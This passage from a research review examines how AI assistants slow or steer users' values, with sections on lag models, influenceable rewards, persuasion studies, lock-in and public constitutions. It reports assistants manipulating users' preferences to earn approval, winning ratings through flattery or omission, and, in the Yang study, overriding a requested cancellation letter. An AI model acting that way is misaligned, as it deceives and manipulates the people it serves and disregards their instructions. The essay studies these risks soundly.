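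An assistant could help by raising w, for example by telling the manager about the sawmill scandal the day it broke. But it would first have to offset the lag it adds. With α equal to λ, it would have to double her learning rate from 0.05 to 0.10 just to bring her lag back to the 0.04 she would have had alone, and with α five times λ, it would have to multiply the rate by six.

An assistant could also lower w. In one extension of the model, the assistant filters the user's information, so part of what she takes to be the state of the world is the assistant's picture of her. If this applies to half of what she learns, her lag at the original speed rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

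### Sudden shocks

The main simulations follow 1,000 pairs of users and assistants for 10,000 steps in a space with 60 axes. Everybody shares the same conditions on 40 of these axes, and the other 20 concern only a local group. The simulations also include small random changes in each user's values and a pull towards the average values of her neighbours in a social network.

Tomašev and colleagues simulated an abrupt change, such as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis, by moving E 0.8 units in a random direction. They counted the steps until average benefit returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants' influence was stronger, and it slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Faster updating removed much of the delay.

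The equations give the size of the effect for a single pair with no neighbours or random changes. The table, which is not from the paper, lists how long the user takes to move 90% of the way to the new conditions after a jump, with w fixed at 0.05.

| Influence strength α | Updating rate λ | Steps to cover 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 287 |
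| 0.5 | 0.5 | 93 |

In another simulation, conditions shifted by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new conditions and kept using their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe the latter users as trapped and connect the result to lock-in, a state in which people's values stop adapting because the systems around them keep reinforcing those values.

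"Trapped" seems too strong a word for the effect of a single shock, because an appendix to the paper proves that the effects of any one shock eventually die away, whatever the settings. With α at 0.5 and the default learning rates, a user would still have 37% of the distance to cover when the run ended, so the run was too short to distinguish slow recovery from none. Slow recovery can still amount to lock-in if shocks are frequent. A user who needs 287 steps to recover will never catch up if conditions jump every 100 steps.

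### How groups lose their differences

Local differences disappear in the model when people influence one another strongly. Suppose two groups are best served by opposite values, +1 and −1 on some axis. If experience is the only influence, each group reaches its own best position. As the social pull grows relative to w, both move towards 0, which suits neither. With the default settings for w and social pull, they stop at about +0.33 and −0.33.

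Assistants that learn only from their own users don't cause this loss. When conditions don't change, each assistant eventually catches up with its user and stops shifting her values, so α doesn't affect the result. The network of social ties matters much more. In a simulation with ten groups and random ties, the groups merged into one. When users could reconnect every ten steps to the ten people with the values closest to their own, the groups stayed distinct but became cut off from each other.

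Assistants do reduce differences if their developers train them towards one set of values, as a company does when it writes a constitution. In another extension, each assistant's picture is a mixture of its user's values and the developer's. If the mixture is equal, α is 0.1 and the developer's values are at 0, the two groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 even if nobody talks to anyone else. Assistants that train on one another's output can also converge when they exchange data much faster than they learn from their users, even if the users have never met.

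A lag can also spread through social ties. In a random network, if a tenth of the population is stuck with outdated pictures, the whole population's tracking worsens by about a tenth. It worsens much more when the people who are stuck are the few who have most of the connections.

### Fixed and adaptive personalisation

When values drift steadily, the user's lag rises with the strength of the assistant's influence, α, whatever the other settings, so the best fixed influence is the weakest possible. The simulations show one exception, which occurs when users' values fluctuate a great deal at random. Weak influence then leaves too much noise and lowers benefit, so stronger influence can help.

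Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive rule for the assistant's influence, α, which falls while the user is far from E and returns to its normal level once she has caught up. In a simulated shock with α at 0.8, fixed influence kept the user near her old values, while adaptive influence let her move away from them. But reducing α alone left the assistant's picture of her near the old position, so the assistant pulled her back as its influence recovered. Raising λ at the same time prevented this because the assistant's picture then moved with her.

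The rule depends on the user's distance from E, which no assistant can measure. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on substitute signals, and that it could swing back and forth if it adjusted rapidly. The rule also treats a user who disagrees the same as one who has failed to keep up. If the manager were the only buyer in the trade who refused wood from old forests on principle, her assistant would treat her refusal as a failure to keep up.

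Raising λ is the more practical remedy because it requires no knowledge of E, but an assistant that updates very quickly will follow passing moods. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests agents that separate fleeting wants from the lasting values a person would endorse on reflection. In the model's terms, such an agent would have several updating rates. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) supports this with 1,554 patterns of interest drawn from real users' activity. In 77% of them, people kept returning to the same interest, so an old record does little harm. In 13%, the interest faded, so the assistant should give the record less weight.

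*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives a small example of selective updating. One memory system kept an edited summary for a test user, in which it crossed out her old taste for spicy food and pork but preserved her usual limit on delivery times. Over 20 tasks, it served her better than a system that only retrieved old records.

Current assistants seem to update well when users announce a change and poorly when the assistants have to infer it, so no single value of λ describes them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated users whose preferences changed after a life event, such as a promotion. The users mentioned the event but not the new preference. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, though the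 researchers had kept only difficult ones. Adding a single sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

An assistant can also receive a new instruction and still act on outdated information about the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people in which some assistants replaced a requested cancellation letter with one that only suspended the arrangement. Of the people given the substitute letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel. Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants carry out each request faithfully, so their model leaves out this kind of failure.

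### Dropping the model's assumptions

The model assumes that each user has a single best set of values, given from outside, and that moving towards it is good for her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for example when a society erodes protections for human rights. An assistant that keeps its user 0.8 behind such a change may be protecting her. Without the assumption that moving towards these values is good for her, the formulas still describe how far she trails them, but they no longer show that trailing is bad or support keeping α low.

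The gap between a user's values and the assistant's estimate of them does not depend on this assumption. If the values move at speed v, for good or bad reasons, the estimate lags by v/λ. This gap is also the part of the model that developers can test, by asking users directly.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject a single fixed target. They treat preferences as layers that people build over time, partly through their dealings with AI. On that view, the important question is whether the assistant shapes its user's values legitimately, and distance from E is the wrong measure of success. The model offers no way to answer that question, because α has the same effect on the equations whether the assistant persuades the user with reasons or wears her down.

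The drag on the user also depends on the assumption that an assistant learns only from her past, but many assistants can read the news. An assistant that also learns directly from conditions, at a rate μ, can be modeled by adding a term μ(E − M) to its equation, which the paper does not do. The drag then disappears when μ equals w, the rate at which the user herself learns from conditions. If the assistant learns faster than she does, she lags less than she would alone. With μ at 0.2, her lag at the original speed would fall to about 0.023, compared with 0.04 without an assistant.

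Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. In their simulation, 1,000 people try to find the behaviour that works in a changing world. They can make the effort to experiment for themselves or copy an AI system that has learned from everybody. Because copying is easier, fewer people experiment, and in the long run the population does no better than it would without AI. It does worse if the AI is updated infrequently, especially when the world changes quickly. But the whole population's understanding improves if the AI can learn reliably and with little effort directly from the world. An AI that often learns wrong lessons does harm unless people check its answers and experiment for themselves when it fails.

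This simulation is about which behaviour works, and an assistant can check such a fact more easily than it can discover what a community ought to value. Even so, the simulation and the extended equations both indicate that assistants need not hold people back. Assistants may still do so if they consult only their record of the user or if they misread the world.

The basic model also has no institutions, because E moves at its own pace regardless of what people think. In an extension by Tomašev and colleagues, outside forces such as technology still push E forward, but people's average values also pull E towards them at a rate κ, which stands for how quickly institutions adapt. The common speed of change then becomes v/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)). With κ at 0.05 and the default settings, society moves at half the speed of the outside push if nobody has an assistant, and at a third of it if everybody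 does. The researchers call this "double stagnation", because assistants slow people down and people then slow their institutions.

The user's lag falls in this version, from 0.08 to about 0.027, because the norms around her change more slowly when she lags behind them. Someone who measured only the distance between people and their institutions would see an improvement, even though both were responding more slowly to the pressure for change. The conclusion that assistants delay change therefore still holds when institutions are included, but a small lag is no longer good evidence that a society is adapting well.

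Even this version omits courts and regulators that act on the assistant directly. A law requiring independent proof of origin would change what the timber firm instructs its agent to do, even if the manager's values had not changed. In the equations, this would add another pull on M towards E, and a pull as strong as the user's own learning rate would be enough to cancel the drag.

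## How assistants change the preferences they follow

The equations of lag describe an assistant that slows its user down by accident, but training can also reward an assistant for influencing its users. An assistant trained to earn approval can score well by changing what its users approve of instead of serving them better. The furniture maker's agent could please the purchasing manager by finding clean oak, or by persuading her that journalists had exaggerated the sawmill scandal. She would rate the agent just as highly in the second case, and perhaps more highly, because the oak would be cheaper.

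### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this circularity mathematically. Developers usually model a decision problem as a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, her moods and anything else that affects how she judges an outcome. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. The same action can therefore have two different scores, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

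In the paper's main example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob gives a day of nothing a score of 10 and a day of conspiracy theories a score of −100. One day of exposure turns him into a believer, who gives a day of nothing −100 and a day of conspiracy theories 100. The table adds a third action that is not in the paper, showing him a documentary about conspiracy theories, with scores invented for illustration.

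| Daily action | Score from Bob now | Score from Bob as a believer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Show the documentary | −10 | 40 | 15 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Doing nothing scores highest under Bob's earlier preferences, conspiracy theories score highest under his later ones, and the documentary scores highest on average. Averaging also requires the two sets of scores to be on the same scale. If the later Bob's scores were all twice as large, conspiracy theories would average 50 and the documentary 35, so the recommendation would change even though neither version of Bob had changed his ranking.

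Another option is to score each day by the preferences Bob has on that day. The first day of conspiracy theories then scores -100, and every later day scores 100. The total is 0 over two days, compared with 20 for doing nothing, and 100 over three days, compared with 30. A system that plans at least three days ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement come close to this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training on people's comparisons of finished answers is more like judging by later preferences, since raters choose between answers after the answers have affected them. A model can win such a comparison through flattery or by leaving out inconvenient facts.

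Limiting how far ahead a system plans is only a partial remedy. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion but encourages clickbait, which increases engagement today and erodes trust later. Following a person's original preferences can also go wrong. If Bob already believes the theories when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have drifted away. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

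They compared eight such rules and found that each either allows influence people might reject or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Small constructed examples can prove that a rule sometimes fails, but they can't show how often it would fail with real users. The failure rate depends partly on how easily AI systems can change people's minds.

### How far AI systems move people

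*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

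| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, 43 practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

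The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

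The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 points.

But most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. These figures probably overstate the lasting effect of one conversation with an ordinary assistant, since the AI had instructions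 to persuade. They may understate the effect of an assistant that someone uses every day, because no experiment tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Studies of writing assistants are closer to everyday use, because the user is seeking help with a text and not looking for a debate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

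Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants who received slanted autocomplete suggestions expressed attitudes closer to the AI's position in a survey after the writing task. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the effect.

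*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI, suggests how this happens. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own view, and then developed the idea it gave them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. If the timber manager drafts a purchasing policy this way and the first suggested sentence is about cost, she may write a policy about cost without ever deciding that cost matters most.

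When many people use the same assistant, such effects can make their writing more alike. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which the similarity of essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were, and Indian writers using AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms. People who write similar essays may still think differently, but if developers later train a model on those essays, it will learn the narrower range of views either way.

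### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. It predicts that as this loop repeats, views will become less diverse and a population may settle permanently on a false belief.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and tells the AI her current estimate and how confident she is. The AI gives each person's report a weight a, combines the reports and announces the result. Each person then adds that result to her own evidence with a weight b. If b is 1, she trusts the AI's belief as much as her own.

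The one mistake people in the model make is treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, which it already includes. They therefore count their own evidence again every time they consult it. Each round trip through the AI multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)ab. If this product is 0.9, each repetition adds less confidence than the last, and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the right answer. If it is 1.1, recycled confidence grows about 117-fold in 50 round trips, while the evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later. In all 15 simulations Qiu and colleagues ran at 1.1, the group settled on a wrong number.

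With 100 people, lock-in looks almost unavoidable because weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, but this assumes that the weight the AI gives each person does not shrink as the group grows. If it gave each of 100 people a weight of one hundredth, the product would equal b, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI acquires independently of its users also work against lock-in. Many preferences have no correct value, so only the model's account of growing confidence and convergence applies to them.

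The second part of the paper replaces the numbers with opinions in words. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano simulated 100 people, with views taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that read all their views and announced a summary, after which the simulated people revised their opinions. The researchers repeated this for up to 200 rounds on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. The average opinion on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

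It is hard to say how much of this came from the feedback loop. One model played every role, so its own biases could have moved everyone in the same direction. The simulated people also had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from the world, which is the main thing that might change real people's minds.

To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then scored the diversity of a set of messages from 0 to 1, based on the size of the smallest branch that two randomly chosen concepts from the set usually share. A larger branch means more diversity. The main tests used the 2.5%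 of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test, and each change was statistically significant on the main measure. Most of the other measures agreed, though one turned upwards after the last GPT-3.5 switch.

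A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the associations were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Significance is also a poor guide to the size of an effect here, because in a collection this large even a slight change in trend can be significant.

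The drops may have other causes. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or a new version may have attracted different tasks. Qiu and colleagues argue that most such influences change gradually and wouldn't produce a sudden bend in the trend, but they say they do not know why the drops occurred. The data also shows only what people typed, which is an incomplete guide to what they believed. Someone who used to ask about religion and now asks for help with spreadsheets has not necessarily lost her religious views. The new model's style alone could also cause a drop at a version switch, even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. WildChat gives weak support to the idea that new versions narrow what people write about, and offers little evidence on whether their beliefs have locked in.

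Influence can also work against lock-in. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women with AI suggestions. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and suggestions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They also cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that talking with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to believe such theories.

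Lock-in requires influence that pushes many people the same way, lasts, and keeps new evidence from undoing it. The persuasion experiments found strong influence that mostly faded, so they support the first step of the hypothesis and weaken the case for the last. The fading is less reassuring if people consult the same assistant every day, because its influence might then never have time to wear off.

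### When is influence legitimate?

An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be useless as a teacher or a therapist, so developers need some way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues show that preference scores alone cannot be used to distinguish the two. In another of their examples, a tired woman called Diana does not want her AI trainer to push her to exercise, but is glad it did once she has started. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but most people would approve of her trainer and object to Bob's conspiracy theories. Any test therefore has to consider how the change happened or whether the new belief is true.

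A strict consent rule would forbid some corrections that many people would welcome. For example, a man who believes the moon landings were staged might ask an assistant to help him write a post about it, then give up the theory when the assistant presents evidence against it, without ever having consented to the correction. The assistant could ask first, but if he refused, it would have to choose between helping to spread a falsehood and turning down the request. People can also consent to conflicting things at different times. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice consents both when she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and when she later tells it to order some.

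A better sign in the moon-landing case is that the assistant gave reasons the man could check. Slanted autocomplete fails this standard because it changes people's views without offering an argument they can recognise. The standard's weakness is that people may not check. Nobody can examine 37 claims in 14 minutes, and participants in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false ones. An assistant that makes fewer claims and gives a source for each would be easier to check. It would probably also be less persuasive, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff.

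Reversibility gives odd results as a safeguard. If it means being able to restore the old belief, an honest correction fails the test because the man cannot forget the evidence. Bob's conversion passes, because in the example a single day without conspiracy theories returns him to his former self. It makes more sense to ask whether a person would still change his mind if he met good evidence on the other side. A manipulative assistant fails this test if it teaches its user to distrust every other source. Actions need stricter treatment than beliefs because an opinion may fade within months, but money given away or a signed timber contract cannot be taken back.

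A person's later endorsement of a change is the least reliable test on its own, because Bob the believer is as glad to have been converted as the man is to have been corrected. A system trained on approval will tend to produce this gladness. Endorsement would mean more if the person first learned how the assistant had influenced him and heard the case for his old view. Even then, there is reason for caution, because participants in the writing experiments kept their shifted attitudes after researchers told them about the bias.

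Two stricter rules from Carroll and colleagues don't rely on approval after the fact. One compares a person's preferences with those she would have had if the system had done nothing. Under this rule, correcting the man who believes the moon landings were staged would count as improper influence if he would otherwise have kept his belief, but nobody can observe what he would have thought without AI. The other rule permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after, considers the result at least as good as inaction. The man presumably objects to being corrected, so the assistant would have to stay silent, and it would also have to leave Diana on the sofa.

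A more promising idea is to consult people's preferences about how their preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues mention this idea but do not build it into their mathematics. The man may hate being contradicted and still believe he should change his mind when the evidence is against him. Diana may have asked her trainer last week to ignore her excuses. Following such standing wishes allows both kinds of help without counting every change as a success just because the person ends up happy with it. It works best when the assistant also gives reasons the person can check, because an assistant can also flatter people into giving it more freedom to influence them.

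All these tests are weaker if developers learn what a person wants only after the assistant has influenced her. As Carroll and colleagues point out, retraining on newly collected preferences may not undo lock-in. If the developer asks Bob again once he believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them. A developer therefore needs some evidence that the assistant hasn't influenced, such as what Bob said before he used it or what similar people who have never used it think.

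## Asking the public again, and whose answer counts

A developer can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from old text, ratings and chats. The people running the exercise choose the participants, collect their views, combine these into a model specification, train a model on it and check how the model's behaviour has changed. Their decisions at each stage affect whose views end up in the model.

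### From a sample of the public to a trained model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that went through every stage. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran it, and they believe it produced the first language model trained on principles that members of the public wrote.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its software could not also match them by race. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. A similar filter would exclude fewer people today, but it would exclude those whose answers AI is least likely to have influenced.

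The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They also removed one that asked the AI to report illegal activity, because a new constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. This meant that the public could ask only for what this training method could deliver.

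The researchers combined the votes using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorts participants into groups whose members vote alike, and here it found two. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. If everyone in one group agrees and the other group is evenly split, the score is only 0.5, even if the first group is twice as large, so that 83% of all participants agree.

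The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought the training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged statements that repeated an idea and reworded the rest as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

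In this kind of training, a model writes pairs of answers to a request, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes such answers more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was relatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer.

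Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models differed by 22 rating points on harm, so one would win about 53% of comparisons. The researchers label this score "harmfulness" in a table and "harmlessness" in the text, so it is unclear which model did better.

None of these tests directly measured how well a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. A developer could therefore consult the public carefully and still not know whether a given principle had changed the model's behavior.

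*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because either of the two voting groups could in effect veto a statement, but smaller minorities had no such protection. Suppose 5% of participants, spread evenly over both groups, reject a statement that everyone else accepts. It still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily qualifies. If the statement is about how an assistant should treat people with a certain disability, and the 5% are the people who have it, the score doesn't reflect that they have the most at stake.

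### AI as a mediator

People using Polis can vote on a statement but cannot explain what would make it acceptable to them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that lets people explain this. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

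Participants usually worked in groups of five. Each spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and showed the group the leading drafts. Members then ranked the drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions for them to rank. Each question took about 15 minutes, and members never spoke to one another.

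In each of 75 groups, the researchers gave one randomly chosen member some training and had them write rival statements, with a bonus for each one the group preferred. Groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and nobody could criticise and improve their drafts, so the result is a poor guide to how the system would compare with a professional who could talk to the group.

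Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this figure by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in a comparison experiment in which participants only read and rated one another's opinions.

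Tessler and colleagues trained the system to win approval, so it might have won some of it by changing what people approved of. They checked whether groups that saw more statements favouring the majority moved further towards the majority, and found no such link. This counts against the crudest kind of bias, though persuasive wording could still have had an effect. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had 36% of the weight in the revised statements. In the final opinions, however, the majority had grown in 29 to 32% of discussions, compared with 20 to 26% for the minority.

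The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, representative of the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, a standard part of such events, so participants could learn only from one another and the machine's summaries.

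Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss how to extend AI mediation beyond groups of five. Most of them also worked on the original experiments, so this is not an independent assessment. A language model can read a thousand opinions at once, but nobody can easily check whether its summary is faithful to them. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. People could inspect every intermediate statement. They haven't tested this, and it could lose the views of scattered minorities. A view held by one person at every table has 100 supporters, but it disappears in the first round if each table's statement leaves it out.

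Other critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several of them. Among them, Volpe points out that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Others object that choosing what the system should maximise is already a political decision, and that people cannot see whose opinion produced which phrase. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

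Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To find out where a clause came from, the system would rewrite the statement without one person's contribution and check whether the clause changed. Each participant would get three challenges per round, and people whose views few others share would get more. The proposal is still only a design, but it would help the scattered minority more than another round of voting would.

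### What a vote leaves out

Votes and rankings record what people endorse but not why. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this loses too much. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, and may have no single scale on which to compare, say, a career with time for their children. If they don't, a system that scores both on one scale has invented their relative worth. The paper also doubts that adding up many people's preferences shows what is good for them or what they would find acceptable.

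Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a judgement about a particular norm from an overall preference. The timber manager may believe that purchasing agents should demand proof of origin and still prefer the cheap oak when money is short. A developer that collects preferences would learn only that she wants the cheap oak. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, and they think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

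The public constitution supports this distinction. The model trained on it matched American political opinion slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which can be impartial without sharing their views, so the weaker match would look like a failure only if the goal were to reproduce those views.

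Preferences still have some advantages. They are easy to collect, and counting them gives officials and researchers less room to overrule people in the name of what those people really value. Role-based standards also raise again the question of who takes part, because someone has to decide who has a stake in how an assistant behaves.

*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the criticism to written principles. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model has to guess. Public input can make this worse by adding vague suggestions such as "The AI should be fun".

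The paper proposes an alternative it calls thick models of value. These set rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, but leave open which values people should hold. The paper's main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of the paper, developed with others. They asked Americans how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

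| Method | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Vote | How many people want the assistant to recommend keeping the baby, and how many want it to recommend an abortion |
| Written principle | "Pro-life", "pro-choice" or "follow Biblical teachings" |
| Moral graph | What people think deserves attention in this situation, and which of two such considerations they judge wiser |

A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Some people at first wanted the assistant to tell the girl that the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience and connect the decision to her faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser in that situation. These judgements link the values into a graph, which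 software uses to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

A developer could do more with this record than with a count of votes. It gives an assistant something to do for the girl without taking a side, and because it includes the situation, nobody has to assume that the same value should govern advice about tax. But the interviewer is a language model, and people who write with such models tend to adopt their suggestions. A participant who begins with scripture and ends with mentors may have uncovered a deeper value or simply gone along with the model. The method also filters out statements it classes as ideological, and a believer could fairly reply that obeying scripture is her value. The 89% is useful evidence that people accepted the procedure, but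 it doesn't establish that the graph describes them correctly. Turning the winning values into an assistant's answers is a separate step that the method does not include.

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that institutions use the same kind of record. A recommender system now reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to a measure of engagement, the company reduces that to a count of daily users, and the market reduces it to quarterly revenue. Each step loses more of what the user wanted. One proposal is an AI intermediary that bargains on behalf of thousands of consumers and pays an assistant's developer according to how much the consumers' lives improve by their own standards. That would give the developer a reason to care about more than engagement, but only if someone can measure the improvement in a way the developer can't game. The paper describes thick models as mostly theoretical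 so far.

### When communities do not agree

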